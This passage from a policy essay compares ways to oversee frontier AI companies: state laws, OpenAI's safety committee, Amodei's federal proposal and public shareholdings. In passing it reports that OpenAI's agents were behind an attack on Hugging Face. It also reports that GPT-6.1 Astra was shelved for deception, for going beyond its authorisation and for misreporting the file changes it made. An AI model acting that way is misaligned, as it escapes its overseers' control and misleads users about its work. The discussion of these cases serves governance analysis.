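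The Illinois law is similar but will also require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), no other state had required this. An auditor could find that a company had skipped a test it promised to run, something the company might not disclose in its own reports.

New York's $1 million fine is only 0.2% of annual revenue even for the smallest developer the law covers. A company that earns $10 million a week from a new model would earn that back in less than a day, though the bad publicity might cost it more.

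The 72-hour deadline also helps only once a company knows that something has gone wrong. OpenAI took a week to realise that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face, and found out only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A company that breaks its published framework risks a penalty under California's law, but it writes the framework itself, so it can lower that risk by promising less. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework promises more. Not For Private Gain points out that only the older document commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability in fields such as hacking. The older document also promises to work with outside testers, whereas the newer one says only that OpenAI "may" seek their input.

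OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework covers practices beyond current legal requirements. Separating legal duties from voluntary ones is reasonable, since a company that risked a fine for every ambitious promise might make fewer of them. But it leaves some of OpenAI's most important promises, including the one to stop development, outside the document that California can enforce.

The compliance framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the July incident involved models in internal training and testing. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, had examined this gap the year before. Its paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed American and European legal texts and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover a company's internal use of a model. A regulator could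 argue for that reading, but a law that named internal use would be much easier to enforce.

### Amodei's plan for federal legislation

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants stronger federal rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies, with access that *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as "employee-like". Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

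An outside evaluator working beside OpenAI's engineers might have recognised the danger in the traffic the engineers noticed in May, or at least reported it to someone who could. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give evaluators this kind of access. But Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that independent evaluators can currently look and warn but have no authority to stop anything. Amodei's plan would give that authority to the government.

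After the July incident, OpenAI itself paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. It restarted the largest on 28 August, after introducing stricter security requirements. Under Amodei's plan, the government could presumably have ordered such a pause and decided when to end it.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a CNBC article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That ability is useful only if someone has the information and authority to order a shutdown.

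Amodei's interest in the rules is an obvious reason for suspicion. Responding to an earlier version of the plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". Strict rules could protect the leading companies, which can best afford to comply. But a government power to block training would also apply to Anthropic, and Congress could write the rules so that the companies don't choose the evaluators.

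### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). The model also fell short in telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the company had found high levels of deception in the model, which would also go beyond a request without asking for further instructions.

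The agreements with the two states contain the duty that best fits this decision. Whether to release a deceptive model is a safety question, so OpenAI's directors could not lawfully put the lost sales ahead of the mission. The safety committee could have halted the release even if the model had stayed within every formal threshold. That power matters because an agent can exceed its instructions without being capable enough to cross a threshold for hacking or weapons. But none of the reports mentions the committee or the attorneys general, and Jain described the decision as based on OpenAI's own standards.

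The state laws had less influence on OpenAI's decision. New York's and Illinois's were not yet in force. California's required OpenAI to follow its published framework, but there is no report that releasing the model would have violated that framework. The public learned of the decision when OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal story, not through a legally required disclosure.

OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Businesses will not keep paying for a programming agent that changes files without permission and then misreports what it did. The company was still under scrutiny for the July incident. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch for safety, but it is weak evidence that public duties were the reason. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2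 Astra, that month.

### Five conditions without a shareholding

| Condition | OpenAI's safety committee | State laws | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Its chair receives everything the company's directors do | Published frameworks and incident reports; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Outside tests and evaluators inside companies |
| A right that covers the decision | Can halt a release | Can penalise a breach of the duties | Government could block risky training |
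| Expertise | Led by a computer scientist; no known staff | Depends on the officials each state hires | Evaluators could supply it |
| A motive to put safety first | Must consider only the mission | Enforcers have no stake in the company's profits | The same, unless the government buys shares |
| Freedom to use the right | All members but the chair also sit on the company's board | Free to act within the law | Would depend on the agency's independence |

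The committee comes closest to meeting all five conditions today, but it oversees only one company and may not hear of a problem in time. The state laws cover many more companies but rely heavily on what those companies report. A state office with a few generalists could easily miss a warning in a long technical framework, just as America's road-safety regulator missed one in the police report on GM's defect. The office would also have to compete with AI companies to hire people who could read such a document properly.

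Amodei's plan would address these weaknesses, but it is only a proposal. Its evaluators would also need protection from dismissal by the companies they evaluate, because fear of losing their jobs would give them a reason to stay quiet.

### What shares could add

A shareholding could give the public a financial return that safety laws do not provide. Suppose an AI company makes no profit but its value doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion. A tax on profits raises nothing that year, while a 5% stake gains $5 billion in value. The government could use that money to support people who lose their jobs to AI, though it would first have to sell shares or wait for dividends. The gain would not depend on the company testing its models more carefully.

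A seat on the board could have more effect on safety, because a director hears about plans early and can ask questions that lawmakers didn't think to put in a statute. But an observer can hear the same discussions, and Kolter has that role because two states insisted on it. A statute could require every frontier company to admit a public observer with technical training. The observer would have no vote, unlike the directors that Sanders's commission would choose. That would be a disadvantage on a divided board, but a smaller one if a regulator could act on what the observer learned.

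OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the company's directors through a special class of stock, so its control does not depend on its 26% stake. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has not said whether the 5% it offered the government would come from new shares or from the nonprofit's holding. If all 5% came from the nonprofit, its stake would fall to about 21%, but it would still appoint the directors, and its committee could still halt a release.
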